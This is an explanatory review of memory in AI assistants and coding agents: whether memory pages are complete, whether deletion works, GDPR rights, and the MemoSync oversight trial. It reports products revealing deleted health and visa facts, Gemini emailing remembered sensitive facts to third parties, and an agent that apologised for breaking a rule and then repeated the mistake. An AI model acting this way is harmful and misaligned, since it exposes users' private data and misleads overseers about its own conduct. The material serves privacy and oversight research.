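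The researchers argue that an agent's memory may contain private information that the user doesn't want the agent to consider or that an attacker could extract, and false inferences that the user should be able to correct. They also want to reduce the imbalance that arises when an agent has information its user lacks. They note that laws already regulate interfaces, for example by requiring a one-click unsubscribe button in marketing emails in the United States, Britain, the European Union and Canada.

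Editable memory makes products easier to use, so companies already have a reason to offer it. Feng and colleagues still want a legal requirement, in case developers remove the feature for convenience, under market pressure or after A/B testing. Willison's experience supports their case. In April 2025, OpenAI kept its list but added a kind of memory that the list didn't show, so the list that had given users control now covered only part of what the assistant remembered.

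The researchers' own priorities weaken the case for acting on memory first. They recommend that regulators start with the features companies have the least incentive to provide, such as a display of whether an agent's sandbox, the closed environment it works in, is still secure. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot already have some kind of memory page, so merely requiring one would change little. Requiring the page to show everything that can affect an answer would demand much more, but it would also be harder to enforce, because an inspector would have to compare the page with the company's internal records. The researchers do want government AI safety institutes and independent evaluators to check that required features behave as expected.

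They also want regulators to stop companies from hiding memory controls deep in a settings menu. They suggest "requiring a minimum number of clicks", presumably meaning a limit on the clicks needed to reach the controls. In Microsoft's instructions for Copilot, the user opens a menu, then the chat settings, then personalization, and then a link for managing saved memories. A limit would shorten such routes, but it wouldn't help people who don't know there is a memory page, and most participants in the study by Xu and colleagues didn't find the page unaided.

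## Whether the memory page is complete and deletion works

Someone who finds the memory page still needs to know whether it lists everything the assistant can use, and whether deleting an item there stops the assistant from using it. Anthropic tells Claude users that the list of topics contains everything Claude remembers, but OpenAI warns that ChatGPT's summary may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or drawn from sources it doesn't display individually.

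Outsiders can't read the companies' databases, so *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) gave five products information about invented people and then tried to retrieve it.

### Two invented users

The researchers invented two users and gave each values for 83 attributes in 11 categories, including health, finances, family and life events. They chose rare but plausible values, such as an uncommon chronic illness in a young adult, so that a product that stated one was probably remembering it, not guessing. A language model wrote conversations in which the users mentioned these facts while getting help with everyday tasks, such as writing an email or planning a budget. The users never asked the product to remember anything. In June and July 2026, software typed the conversations into the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion app Replika.

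When the researchers repeated the experiment with pasted text that contained words like "remember", most of the products stored more. The figures below are for the ordinary conversations unless otherwise noted.

To measure what each product had saved, the researchers deleted all the chats but kept the saved memory. They then read the memory page, asked general questions such as "What do you remember about me?", and asked about each attribute by name. They counted an attribute as stored if its value appeared on the page or in any answer.

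### What the memory pages left out

ChatGPT's memory page showed 33 of the 83 attributes (39.8%). Specific questions recovered 59 (71.1%), a difference of 26 attributes, or 31.3 percentage points.

| Product | On the memory page | General questions | Specific questions | Gap between page and specific questions (points) | Found by any method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 39.8% | 31.3% | 71.1% | 31.3 | 80.7% |
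| Gemini | 0% | 16.9% | 30.1% | 30.1 | 33.7% |
| Copilot | 0% | 18.1% | 34.9% | 34.9 | 39.8% |
| Claude | 25.3% | 6.0% | 25.3% | 0.0 | 31.3% |
| Replika | 38.6% | 42.2% | 48.2% | 9.6 | about 59% |
| Mean | 20.7% | 22.9% | 41.9% | 21.2 | 48.9% |

On average, the memory pages showed about half as much as specific questions recovered. The difference between the two totals understates what was missing from the pages, because the two methods did not find all the same facts. In ChatGPT, the three methods together found 67 attributes, 34 of which were missing from its page. For Claude, the two totals were equal, but its page showed only 21 of the 26 attributes that the three methods found.

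Asking once was much less effective than these totals suggest. ChatGPT gave the correct value in only 35.0% of its answers to specific questions. The total of 71.1% is higher because the researchers asked repeatedly and apparently counted an attribute as stored after one correct answer. If a user asks once and ChatGPT says it doesn't know, the user therefore can't conclude that the fact is gone. In one test, Copilot said it didn't have a user's date of birth, then gave it in response to a different prompt.

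Jarin and colleagues attribute the facts missing from the memory page to internal memory that users can't see. Some may instead have come from the chats the researchers had just deleted. OpenAI says deletions can take time to spread through its systems, and that when a user turns off recall of past chats, it schedules what ChatGPT learned from them for deletion within 30 days. The page would be incomplete in either case, but only a gap caused by slow deletion would eventually close.

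The products have also changed. Gemini's zero predates the memory summary Google introduced in November. OpenAI upgraded ChatGPT's memory on 4 June, around the time the audit began. The researchers may have tested the older list, because they deleted ChatGPT's memories through the saved-memories controls. The results are therefore better evidence that a memory page can omit a lot than evidence of how much each product's page omits in December 2026.

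### Asking the assistant what it has stored

In ChatGPT and Claude, general questions recovered fewer attributes than the memory page showed, so they could not replace it. They were more useful in Gemini and Copilot, whose memory pages showed no attributes.

The HEAMS benchmark can test such answers more directly, because its researchers supplied the memories themselves. Goel and colleagues asked an agent 320 questions about what its memory held on some topic. A model judged whether each answer was complete, gave the sources and dates of the memories, and avoided inventing anything. With the five research memory systems, average scores ranged from 65.9% for Letta to 84.0% for a simple system that copies stored entries into the prompt. Answers could earn partial credit, and credit for leaving out unrelated details, so the scores don't measure the share of memories reported. When an answer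 omits a memory, the test also can't show whether the system failed to find it or the agent failed to mention it.

An assistant may also make broader claims about its memory, such as that it has come to understand the user. *Where the Evidence Lives* audited the companion Lita and sorted such claims into supported, contradicted and unresolved. The records fully supported only one of Lita's claims about its memory, that it remembers past conversations.

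Lita's users could type a command to list what it had stored about them, but even a complete list would not have shown that anything had been discarded. Lita kept at most three observations about each of four aspects of a user's behavior. It was supposed to discard those with the lowest confidence, but the programming error kept every observation at the same confidence, so it discarded the oldest. By the end, it had discarded 296 of its 402 observations. The person who talked to Lita most had 12 of 61 observations left, while the person who talked to it least had 10 of 15.

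The audit recommends that developers report how many entries a system writes, merges and discards. It covered one companion, which the researchers built and tested on nine colleagues, so it can't show how common such faults are in other products. But it shows that a list of current entries is not enough to reveal them.

### What remained after a full deletion

Jarin and colleagues next deleted both the chats and the saved memories, waited 48 hours and asked about the facts again. Gemini's option to delete all memories was unavailable, so they deleted only its chats. They also tried indirect prompts, such as tasks that needed the fact, and prompts that pressed the product for an answer.

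The table gives the share of answers that contained the correct fact. "Before" refers to answers given after the researchers had deleted the chats but not the saved memory. The last column also includes the accounts with pasted text.

| Product | Specific questions, before | Specific questions, after | Indirect or pressuring prompts, after | Average of all tests, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35.0% | 26.7% | 6.4% | 17.8% |
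| Gemini | 10.3% | 0.0% | 2.9% | 3.7% |
| Copilot | 24.8% | 23.8% | 13.7% | 10.4% |
| Claude | 10.1% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 2.1% |
| Replika | about 26% | 13.4% | 12.1% | 15.4% |

Deletion worked well in Claude and Gemini, but in ChatGPT it reduced the number of correct answers to specific questions by only about a quarter. After deletion, ChatGPT still disclosed a user's ulcerative colitis, the approval of an American work visa and an estrangement from parents.

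Copilot's results are hard to interpret. Its rate of correct answers hardly changed in the accounts with ordinary conversations, but fell from 33.3% to 1.9% in those with pasted text, so the same controls seem to have worked only in the accounts with pasted text. There were only two invented users, so one failed or delayed deletion could have changed the average a lot.

Some correct answers could also have been guesses, because questions about someone's gender or the number of children in their household have few likely answers. Guessing is a poor explanation for the ulcerative colitis and the visa, though. The best check would have been to ask the same questions in accounts that had never received the facts, but the researchers don't describe any. They had a label for confident but wrong answers, but they don't report how often they used it. Frequent wrong guesses would have made it more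 likely that some of the correct answers were guesses too.

The questioning may also have made the leaks look more frequent than they were. If memory stayed on, an answer that revealed a deleted fact became part of a new chat, which the product could use to answer the next question. One surviving copy of the fact could therefore have produced several correct answers.

Using a model as the judge was probably a smaller problem. GPT-4.1 compared each answer with the invented fact, and its labels matched human labels on 99% of a sample of 500 answers. But the labels only showed whether an answer was correct, not whether it came from memory or a guess.

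The 48-hour wait matters most for ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a deleted chat disappears from the user's account immediately, but OpenAI schedules its permanent deletion within 30 days and may keep it longer for security or legal reasons. If the researchers had asked again after a month, they could have told slow deletion from failed deletion. But users may reasonably expect ChatGPT to stop repeating a fact sooner. Most people in the survey by Malki and colleagues expected immediate deletion. Two days is also a long time for someone who deletes a fact because a partner uses the same account.

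### Remembered facts in emails

Jarin and colleagues also tested whether an assistant acting for its user could pass remembered facts to someone else. They used only Gemini because the other products did not send emails by themselves in the tests. They counted an invented fact as a leak from memory if it appeared in the sent email but not in the conversation that led to it.

Gemini disclosed the fact in 31.9% of the tests, and 59 of the 83 attributes reached a recipient at least once, including a home address, a student's immigration status and emergency treatment after a miscarriage. Gemini leaked identifiers such as passport numbers much less often, at a rate of about 10%.

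The researchers obtained the 31.9% figure using prompts meant to draw facts out and accounts with pasted text, in which Gemini had stored more than usual, so it is not an estimate for ordinary emails. But the test shows that a commercial product can send remembered facts to other people. The benchmarks in HEAMS and by Mireshghallah and colleagues had suggested this, using drafts that nobody sent. Gemini's memory page showed none of the invented facts, so users could not have found and removed them beforehand.

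### Why deleted facts survive

A fact a user mentions once can be stored in several places. It remains in the user's message, the assistant may repeat it in a reply, and the system may save it as an entry or include it in a summary. The company may also keep logs. Deleting one of these copies does not delete the others.

Ohrimenko (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, showed that deletion can fail in three products. ChatGPT mentioned a fact again right after the user had asked it to forget that fact. Copilot removed a fact from its saved memories and said it would not retain the fact, but later referred to it because it was still in the chat. Gemini lets users delete individual prompts, but its replies to those prompts can still contain the deleted information.

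Searching for the fact and deleting every match doesn't solve the problem either. In one of Ohrimenko's examples, a user says they live in Paris, and the assistant acknowledges it. Even after both messages are deleted, a reader could work out where the user lives from later replies that don't state it.

Even with a short context window, a fact can remain available after the message that introduced it drops out, because the model's replies can repeat it. Suppose the model receives only the last five messages, and the user mentioned Paris in the first. When the model writes the eighth message, it can no longer see the first. But it can see the fourth, which it wrote while the first was still in the window and which may mention Paris.

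Ohrimenko therefore proposes a strict rule. When a user deletes a message, the system should also delete every reply the model wrote with that message in its context window, then every reply it wrote with any of those replies in the window, and so on. If *D*(*m*) is the set of messages to delete along with message *m*, then

*D*(*m*) = {*m*} ∪ *D*(*m*₁) ∪ *D*(*m*₂) ∪ …,

where *m*₁, *m*₂ and so on are the replies the model wrote with *m* in its window.

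The rule deletes every reply that could contain the fact, including replies that don't. In an eight-message chat where the model always sees the whole conversation, deleting the user's first message also deletes all four of the assistant's replies, whether or not they relate to Paris. Ohrimenko's own system, DeLLM, reduces this loss by giving the model only the earlier messages relevant to each question, and it records which ones it used.

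Summaries are harder to handle because one summary can draw on many messages. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) planted 35 secrets in conversations and had a small model write memories from them. The model copied 14 secrets exactly into a memory and mentioned the topic of 22. Many systems use logical deletion, which marks an item as deleted but leaves its contents in storage. After logical deletion, an attacker with access to all the files could recover all 35 secrets.

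The proposed solution encrypts every memory with a key computed from the keys of the messages it came from. Destroying one message's key then makes every memory derived from that message unreadable, and the attacker recovered none of the secrets. But this can also destroy a lot of useful memory. A typical system that writes a summary after each session and reads its earlier summaries to do so may base each new one on over a hundred messages. In such a system, forgetting 1% of the messages erased 74.8% of the derived memories.

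Deleting only a limited number of related messages preserves more of the conversation, but it also leaves more evidence of what the user wanted deleted. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (*MemCut*, 2026) wrote 456 secrets into long conversations and marked all the messages that gave evidence of each one. They deleted the messages that stated a secret, then had a model choose ten of 20 other candidate messages to delete as well. Their measure of how much could still be recovered from the remaining messages was still 39 to 76%.

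A company could instead rewrite the summary from the remaining messages. This takes more computing power but keeps information unrelated to the deleted fact. Claude's older memory did roughly this, rewriting its summary every day and leaving out deleted conversations. Anthropic says that in the current version, deleting a chat does not remove the entries Claude made from it, so the user has to delete those separately.

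In ChatGPT, deleted information can also come back. An option called "Delete and turn off memory" deletes what the summary shows but leaves past chats in place. OpenAI says that if the user turns memory back on, ChatGPT may create new memories from those chats. The company may also keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days, for safety and debugging. A log that ChatGPT can't use won't affect its answers, but someone who broke into OpenAI's systems could still find the information in it.

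### Asking an agent to forget or correct something

Many people try to delete a memory by telling the assistant to forget it. HEAMS tested such requests on research systems, using 100 conversations in which the user changed one fact and asked the system to forget another. The system answered the same questions before and after the requests. A deletion counted only if the system could state the fact beforehand and no longer revealed it afterwards. Without the check beforehand, a system with no memory would have passed 94 of the 100 deletion tests because it had no stored facts to reveal.

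| Memory system | Deletions that took effect | Edits that took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Stored entries copied into the prompt | 0% | 0.6% |
| Mem0 | 0% | 2.4% |
| Letta | 19% | 3.7% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 0% | 3.7% |
| MilaMem | 47% | 3.0% |

The zeros reflect functions missing from these set-ups. Mem0 can delete individual records, but the software that connected it to HEAMS didn't make this function available. HippoRAG 2 can delete a passage only if it receives the exact text, so it can't act on a request in everyday language. Deletion might still work in other products built on the same systems.

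MilaMem did have a way to carry out these requests, but more than half still failed. It uses a language model to choose up to five entries that match the request, then hides them from later searches. The agent can still use any matching entry the model misses. Even a successful deletion leaves the original text in a log. MilaMem reports which entries it has hidden but doesn't check whether the same information appears elsewhere.

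The editing test was harder than correcting a single entry because it covered facts that depended on the one the user had changed. For example, if a user says they have moved from Boston to Denver, the agent might store "Denver" correctly but still give Boston time when asked about their time zone. That would count as a failed edit, as would mentioning both the old and the new answer. The low scores suggest that correcting one entry may leave others out of date. They don't mean that a Claude user who corrects a company's name in a topic file has only a 4% chance of success.

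*Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter test, with 135 requests in 50 invented conversation histories. To pass, a system had to have stored the information, stop revealing it even under simple attacks, keep unrelated memories and remain able to learn similar facts later. Some requests concerned conclusions that followed from other facts but that the user had never stated. No system passed on more than 1.5% of the requests, or about two of the 135. The systems either left the information recoverable or deleted far more than the user had asked. The pass rate is far below MilaMem's 47% partly because each request could fail in more ways.

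Neither study tested the delete button on a memory page. A button at least identifies the entry, so the system doesn't have to work out which one the user means. Goel and colleagues recommend giving users a page where they can delete and correct memories themselves, and also improving how systems handle requests.

### Keeping the fact out of memory

A system that never saves a fact doesn't have to find and delete copies of it later. Goel and colleagues gave MilaMem retention rules that blocked most prohibited facts and some permitted ones. These rules also limited what the system could later recall.

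MilaMem may have recalled up to 100% of the prohibited facts without a rule, and recalled at most 15.6% with one. These are upper bounds because the records didn't show whether the system could later retrieve a fact that got past the rule, so the researchers counted every failure as a possible recall. With the rule, recall of permitted facts fell from 100% to 84.5%.

The rule was more successful than MilaMem's deletions, but the two tests aren't directly comparable. The rule test stated each fact in a short, separate sentence that fitted a single category, whereas people often mention an illness, a job and a relative in the same sentence. A rule for saved memories also doesn't remove a fact from the chat itself, so an assistant that recalls past chats may still use that fact.

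Some rules can also apply to what a system has already saved. Anthropic says that if a Claude user turns off the setting for sensitive topics, Claude removes the sensitive entries it has stored. The user doesn't have to look for each one, but this works only for entries that Claude recognizes as sensitive.

### Access, correction and erasure under the GDPR

The GDPR gives people in the European Union legal rights over their personal data regardless of a product's settings. Its broad definition of personal data covers inferences and summaries as well as what the user typed. Companies normally have a month to respond to a request, and can take up to two more months if it is complex.

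The right of access, in Article 15, entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company is processing about them. The company must also explain why it uses the data, who receives it, how long it expects to keep it, and where it got any data that didn't come from the person. The copy should therefore include remembered facts that the memory page leaves out. The law doesn't require the page to be complete, since a company can provide the copy in another way, such as a data export.

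Exports may not solve the problem, however. Anthropic says its exports include all memory data, but *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* reports that the researchers found no memory field when they exported their own data from Claude. The export may have changed since then, or may have included memory in a form they didn't recognize. A user in Europe can ask the company directly for anything that seems to be missing.

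Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data corrected without undue delay. If an assistant has recorded "has coeliac disease" for someone who only said they can't eat gluten, that person can ask the company to correct it. The right also covers any summary that repeats the mistake, so correcting the original entry alone isn't enough. Someone who objects to an accurate entry, such as a record of a miscarriage, would need the right to erasure instead.

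Article 17 requires companies to erase personal data without undue delay in certain circumstances, including when they no longer need the data for its original purpose, when the person withdraws the consent they relied on and no other legal basis applies, and when they processed the data unlawfully. Exceptions include data the company needs for a legal claim or has a legal duty to keep. OpenAI's 30-day schedule is within the usual time for responding to a request, so the leaks after 48 hours don't by themselves show that OpenAI broke the law. If ChatGPT could still state the facts months later, that would be much harder to defend.

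Companies have less excuse for failing to erase memories than for failing to erase training data. In draft guidance that Jarin and colleagues quote, Britain's data protection regulator accepts that erasing data from a trained model may not be possible without retraining. A company can remove a stored memory directly, though it has to keep track of the copies. If it has also used the text for training, erasing the memory doesn't erase the data from the model.

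Jarin and colleagues want regulators to make companies disclose all information about a user that can affect an agent's later behavior. They also call for "functional deletion", which means the agent can no longer retrieve deleted information or use it in an answer or action. This would be a useful test because outsiders can carry it out, but it is weaker than erasure under the GDPR. MilaMem could pass the test by hiding an entry from its searches while keeping the text in a log, where it would still be personal data that the company holds.

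## Whether visible, editable memory improves oversight of an agent

Even a complete memory page with a delete button that always works does nothing for a user who never opens it. Suppose a developer tells a coding agent that it may wipe the database between test runs, and the agent stores "OK to delete the database". The entry is harmless in that project but could be disastrous in the developer's next one, where the database holds customers' orders. To prevent this, the developer has to know the entry exists, be able to delete it or limit it to the first project, and notice if the agent starts to act on it in the second.

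Agent state is everything an agent carries between steps or sessions that can change what it does next, including saved memories, plans, working notes and files it has written for later use. Overseeing this state means knowing what the agent has stored, being able to change it, and noticing when the agent misapplies it.

A memory page mainly helps people see and change what is stored. *Operative Contexts*, a paper on agents with long-term memory, distinguishes stored memory from the "operative context", the information that guides an agent's behavior. It calls failures like the one with the database "silent contextual misalignment", in which outdated, uncertain or wrongly scoped information guides the agent while remaining hidden. A developer could know every entry on the page and still miss such a failure, because the page doesn't show which entries the agent is following at a given moment.

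### The argument for a memory page

The argument that visible, editable memory gives users oversight has four premises:

1. People look at what the agent has stored.
2. They understand what they see, including how it will affect the agent.
3. They correct entries that are wrong, outdated or too broad.
4. The correction takes effect, so the agent behaves differently.

The argument holds only if the user completes all four steps. If a user had an 80% chance of completing each step, and the steps were independent, they would deal successfully with only about 41% of bad entries (0.8⁴).

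There is little sign that people look. Most participants in the experiment for *What should AI forget?* never found the memory page.

Users who don't check a memory page regularly can still use it to investigate a problem, as they would use a bank statement when their balance looks wrong, but only if they notice the problem. Willison could see that something was wrong when ChatGPT put a Half Moon Bay sign in his picture of a dog. An outdated rule about rounding prices is harder to notice, because a coding agent that follows it may produce an online shop that seems fine until the accounts don't add up.

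A user can also read a memory entry without understanding how the assistant will use it. *Transparent by Design, Usable in Practice?* (2026), a usability study of a chatbot that recommends products, concluded that built-in transparency was necessary for understanding but not sufficient. That study concerned shopping advice, but memory entries have a similar problem. "Prefers short emails" is easy to read, but the user can't tell from it whether the assistant will apply it to a letter of condolence. One person Zhang and colleagues interviewed about ChatGPT complained that it reported which memory it had updated but not which one it had used, and wondered whether it used them all.

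Users who notice an agent following an old rule may just state the right one in the next prompt, since that is the quickest fix. This corrects the current task but can leave the bad entry in storage. Users who try to remove the entry can't always tell whether they have succeeded. One participant in *What should AI forget?* deleted something twice and got no notification that it was gone. Another deleted both the memories and the chat to "cover my bases" and was still unsure whether the assistant could use what the chat contained.

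Some corrections fail, as the tests of deletion in ChatGPT and several research systems showed. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, adds that systems designed to forget mostly give old records less weight in searches. Those records remain stored, and the right question can still retrieve them.

Agents also have more places where a fact can survive deletion. *Agentic Memory Management Is the Next Frontier of Information Retrieval* (2026) points out that a memory may have become part of the model's parameters or of a skill (a procedure the agent reuses), and argues that deletion has to remain meaningful even then. In the database example, if the agent had written a clean-up script that wipes the database, deleting the memory entry wouldn't change the script.

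### What twelve developers could see

*MemoSync* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of how people oversee the memory of coding agents. The researchers first interviewed 12 developers for an hour each. Each developer brought a recent project, with its conversation logs and instruction files such as CLAUDE.md, and reviewed it with a researcher.

Eleven of the 12 developers rarely inspected the entries their agents had saved. One opened the list during the interview and found more than a thousand lines, many of them details of how the agent had carried out past tasks. None of the developers kept the memory up to date, and ten usually checked it only when something had gone wrong.

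Checking the entries didn't tell users what the agent was doing with them. Eleven users couldn't tell whether it had used, ignored or misapplied a particular entry. Seven had asked the agent to repeat what it remembered, but couldn't independently verify the answer. One noticed that a reply broke a rule they had set and asked why. The agent apologized, promised to fix the problem, and then repeated the mistake.

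The researchers chose people who used agents on several projects because they were the most likely to have had trouble with memory, so the counts can't be used to estimate how common these problems are. But these developers had a practical reason to care about their agents' memory, and if they seldom read it, there is little reason to expect people who use an assistant for recipes to read it more often.

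### Monitoring and control

Zhang, Li and colleagues use a 1990 theory of human memory by the psychologists Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens to explain the problem. The theory divides memory into an object level, which learns, stores and retrieves, and a meta level, which tracks how well that is going. Monitoring passes information up to the meta level, and control passes decisions back down. For example, a student learning French vocabulary tests herself, finds that she knows the words for food but not for furniture, and spends the next hour on furniture.

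With an agent, the two levels are split between the developer and the agent. The developer judges what the agent should remember and where each memory should apply, while the agent stores, retrieves and uses the entries. A developer who can't see what is stored is like a student who plans her revision without ever testing herself. If the theory is right, an edit button will achieve little by itself, because people can't correct entries well unless they can accurately monitor what is stored.

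### How MemoSync works

The researchers' system, MemoSync, shows the developer the agent's memory before, during and after each turn (the work the agent does in response to one prompt). Their running example is a developer called Ben, who wants to add the payment service Stripe to an online shop that already uses PayPal.

Before the agent starts, MemoSync proposes new entries based on the conversation, such as "All amounts in this project settle in USD". Ben can edit each one, reject it, or accept it for the session, the project or all his work. The system also suggests a useful rule from another of his projects. It rewrites the rule in general terms, then adapts it to the shop, and shows Ben the original, general and adapted versions. Finally, it flags entries that conflict, repeat each other or look outdated. It saves only the changes Ben approves.

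Ben then sees the entries the agent will receive for this turn, with a note on how the agent expects to use each one. He can remove some or add others. As the agent works, it cites entries next to the sentences they relate to. At one point, it cites a rule that the shop must calculate order totals itself, but writes that it will take the total from the customer's request. Ben stops it and writes a correction.

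After the turn, a separate model call reviews the exchange and gives each entry one of four verdicts: it shaped the work, the agent violated it, nothing in the task required it, or it had no visible effect. In Ben's next turn, the agent charges a $12.50 test order as 12.5, although a stored rule requires whole cents (1250). The audit reports the violation even though Ben wasn't watching. He can then require that the agent receive the rule in the next turn.

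The audit has the advantage of not depending on the agent's own account of which entries it followed. But the audit runs on the same underlying system as the agent, so it may miss some of the same mistakes.

### The trial

The researchers compared MemoSync with two ordinary kinds of agent memory in a trial with 132 people, 44 in each group. They recruited through Prolific and required experience with at least one AI coding assistant. Participants built parts of an apartment rental website and a car rental website over four sessions that took about two hours in total. All used Claude Code running on the model DeepSeek V4 Flash.

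In the automatic group, the agent saved up to 50 entries without asking. Participants could read a summary and request changes in a chat, but couldn't edit the entries directly. In the file group, participants and the agent could both freely edit a shared text file called MEMORY.md, and the agent received the full text at every turn. The remaining group used MemoSync.

After each session, participants saw every stored entry and rated from 1 to 5 how completely and accurately they believed the agent remembered it. The researchers used these ratings to calculate monitoring accuracy, or how correctly a person can say what the agent has stored. Participants also rated how closely each entry matched what they wanted the agent to keep. An AI evaluator scored the websites against a benchmark's official checklist.

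| Measure | Automatic memory with a summary | Editable file | MemoSync |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring accuracy (content) | 87.1% | 76.2% | 93.6% |
| Match with what users wanted (content) | 77.6% | 66.2% | 88.0% |
| Task score | 47.7% | 51.1% | 59.8% |
| Checking actions per person | 7.3 | 8.7 | 70.3 |
| Editing or approving actions per person | Fewer than 1 | Fewer than 1 | 25.3 |

MemoSync did significantly better than both alternatives on every measure in the table, if more checking and editing counts as better.

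No group had hidden memory, so the trial can't show whether visible memory is better than hidden memory. MemoSync also differed from the other two in several ways: it proposed entries, showed which ones the agent would use, cited them and audited the result. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate these effects, so a company that copied only the citations might not get the same results.

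### Why the editable file did worst

Participants with the file had the most direct control, since they could read and rewrite every word of it, but they had the lowest monitoring accuracy. The researchers attribute this to the file growing until people lost track of it. The agent was told at every turn to maintain the file, and nothing limited its length. The automatic group had a shorter text to read, and its agent could keep only 50 entries.

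The file group looked at the memory slightly more often than the automatic group but hardly ever changed it. The reported ratio between the groups implies an average of about one editing action for every four people over all four sessions. Participants could also ask the agent to edit the file, and this count may have missed those edits. Even so, being able to edit everything seems to have made little practical difference.

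The file group built better websites than the automatic group, although its members knew less about what the agent had stored. The researchers suggest that the long file preserved details the summaries lost, such as how to call a particular service. If so, a text short enough for a person to oversee may leave out things the agent needs. To avoid this, MemoSync shows people a short version of each entry and keeps further details for the agent to load when a task requires them.

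Neither ordinary kind of memory clearly helped with the task. With no memory and nobody to guide it, the agent scored about 50% on average, close to the scores of both the automatic group and the file group. These differences were not tested statistically.

MemoSync's users already had a significant lead in the first session, when they had no earlier sessions to use. Part of their higher task score may therefore have little to do with carrying memory forward. Reviewing a list of requirements before the agent starts work, and getting a report of broken rules afterwards, would probably improve a programming project even if the agent stored nothing between sessions.

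### What the monitoring score measures

The questionnaire listed only entries that the agent had stored, so the correct rating was always 5. Someone who had never read an entry but trusted the agent completely could have answered 5 every time and scored 100%. Converted back to the original scale, the average ratings were about 4.5 in the automatic group, 4.0 in the file group and 4.7 with MemoSync. The groups may have differed partly in how much they trusted the agent, not only in what they knew.

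The scoring could also penalize honest answers. A participant who gave an entry a 3 because they didn't remember seeing it lost points, while one who had also never seen it but assumed the agent was right lost none. People could answer "I do not know", but the main scores excluded those answers.

Mixing real entries with plausible false ones would have fixed much of this, because participants would have had to tell them apart. Each questionnaire included one item with a specified answer, to catch participants who weren't reading. This check shows that they read the list, but not that they knew what the agent had stored.

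It is still plausible that MemoSync improved users' knowledge, because they had seen and approved many of the entries. But the trial is better evidence that users recognized and endorsed the listed entries than that they could have said what was stored without seeing the list. The list also couldn't reveal what a user wrongly believed the agent had stored, or what the user wanted stored but the agent had not saved.

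Another comparison comes closer to testing whether people notice misapplied memories. Participants rated how far the agent had applied each entry in its work, and an AI evaluator rated the same thing from the code. The average gap between the two ratings was 0.19 points on the five-point scale with MemoSync, 0.42 in the automatic group and 0.38 in the file group.

This measure has a similar weakness. The evaluator found that the agent had carried out most of what participants wanted it to remember, with average scores of roughly 90% or more in every group. Someone who assumed that the agent had applied everything perfectly would have had an average gap of about 0.4 or less. The gaps in the automatic and file groups were no smaller than that. MemoSync's users had a smaller gap, but their agent also followed the entries more closely, so the same assumption would have been more accurate for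 them too. A test of whether people notice misapplied memories would need an agent that misapplies more of them.

### Keeping an entry in its place

The database example is a scope error: the agent uses an entry from one project in another where it doesn't belong. MemoSync labels every entry with a scope, but its users were not significantly better than the automatic group at identifying where entries applied (76.2% against 70.5%). The scopes of stored entries also didn't match users' wishes significantly better overall.

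MemoSync's weakest result came just after participants moved to their second project, when a wrongly scoped entry is most likely to cause trouble. The scope then matched what users wanted for 68.0% of entries with MemoSync, compared with 69.7% with automatic memory. MemoSync was significantly ahead of both alternatives in the second session of each project, so scope may become clearer as people work.

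The choice of projects probably reduced the difference. Both were rental websites built with the same tools, so most rules from one suited the other, and an agent that carried everything over would rarely go wrong. The researchers chose similar projects so that some memory would be worth transferring. They acknowledge that they did not test projects so different that the agent should carry over little of its memory.

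### Ten times as much checking

MemoSync's users made about 70 checks each, compared with about seven in the automatic group and nine in the file group, but they did not report a heavier workload. The researchers also found no difference in usability ratings or active working time. An equivalence test indicated that a workload difference of more than half a standard deviation was unlikely, though a smaller increase is still possible.

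The lack of a detected difference may be due to who started the checks. In the other groups, people had to remember to open the memory panel. MemoSync opened its review steps when there was something to review, so a check could be as simple as reading a line and clicking. The researchers think this is why the extra activity didn't feel like extra work. The checks may also have saved effort elsewhere, for example by reducing the need to repeat instructions.

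For the same reason, the 70 checks shouldn't be counted as 70 decisions to inspect the agent. The 25 edits or approvals include accepting entries that the system had proposed, which the other groups couldn't do. The counts don't show how carefully people read before they clicked. Participants were also paid to spend two hours on the task, and people with their own deadlines may have less patience.

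MemoSync used about 30% fewer tokens per person than automatic memory despite making extra model calls, possibly because the agent received only the entries selected for each turn.

### Whether better knowledge explains the benefit

The researchers also examined why MemoSync's stored entries matched users' wishes more closely. They used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a difference between groups goes through an intermediate factor. The two factors they considered were monitoring accuracy and how fully the agent's work reflected what users wanted it to remember. The outcome was the match in both content and scope.

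Monitoring accuracy accounted for an estimated 20.2 percentage points of MemoSync's advantage over the file (95% confidence interval 9.2 to 30.6). It accounted for an estimated 11.0 points of the advantage over automatic memory, but that interval only just excluded zero (0.01 to 21.5). The other factor made no significant contribution. Zhang, Li and colleagues conclude that monitoring is the main bottleneck, which the theory of monitoring and control predicts.

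This conclusion goes further than the analysis can support. The researchers assigned people to systems, but they couldn't assign them to know more or less about the memory. The same people also gave both sets of ratings, one after the other, for the same entries, so anyone inclined to give high marks would have raised both their monitoring score and their match score. The cause could also run the other way, if people find it easier to recognize an entry they agree with. The researchers describe the analysis as exploratory, and its conclusion is better treated as a hypothesis for a later experiment.

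### A week of ordinary work

Nine other developers then used MemoSync on their own projects for a week. The researchers asked them to spend at least two hours with it, gave them free use of the models and interviewed them at the end.

Some users relied on the records mainly to check on the agent, while others went straight to editing entries or marking them as mandatory. One had a memory file of more than 2,000 lines, too long to review in full, and found it easier to manage when MemoSync proposed changes during the work. Another left the agent running while they wrote a paper and returned to find that the audit had flagged a broken rule. They said they would have missed it in their old way of working. A third saw the agent cite a wrong entry and immediately stopped the agent.

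In the second half of the week's activity, six of the nine let the agent work for longer stretches. One said they had gradually become confident enough to give it complex tasks. This could be a success for oversight, if they delegated more because they could see what the agent was doing and step in when necessary. It could also mean that they had started to rely on the audit. The researchers cite earlier work showing that people who depend on automated aids tend to miss problems the aids don't flag. They didn't measure whether these six still knew what their agents had stored, so the deployment can't show which happened.

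Several participants also wanted fewer confirmations. Two didn't want to approve the agent's selection of entries when the instruction was simple. One thought that once they had stated a preference for a style of variable names, the system should save it without asking. Another wanted the agent to fix any mistakes the audit found, without waiting for approval.

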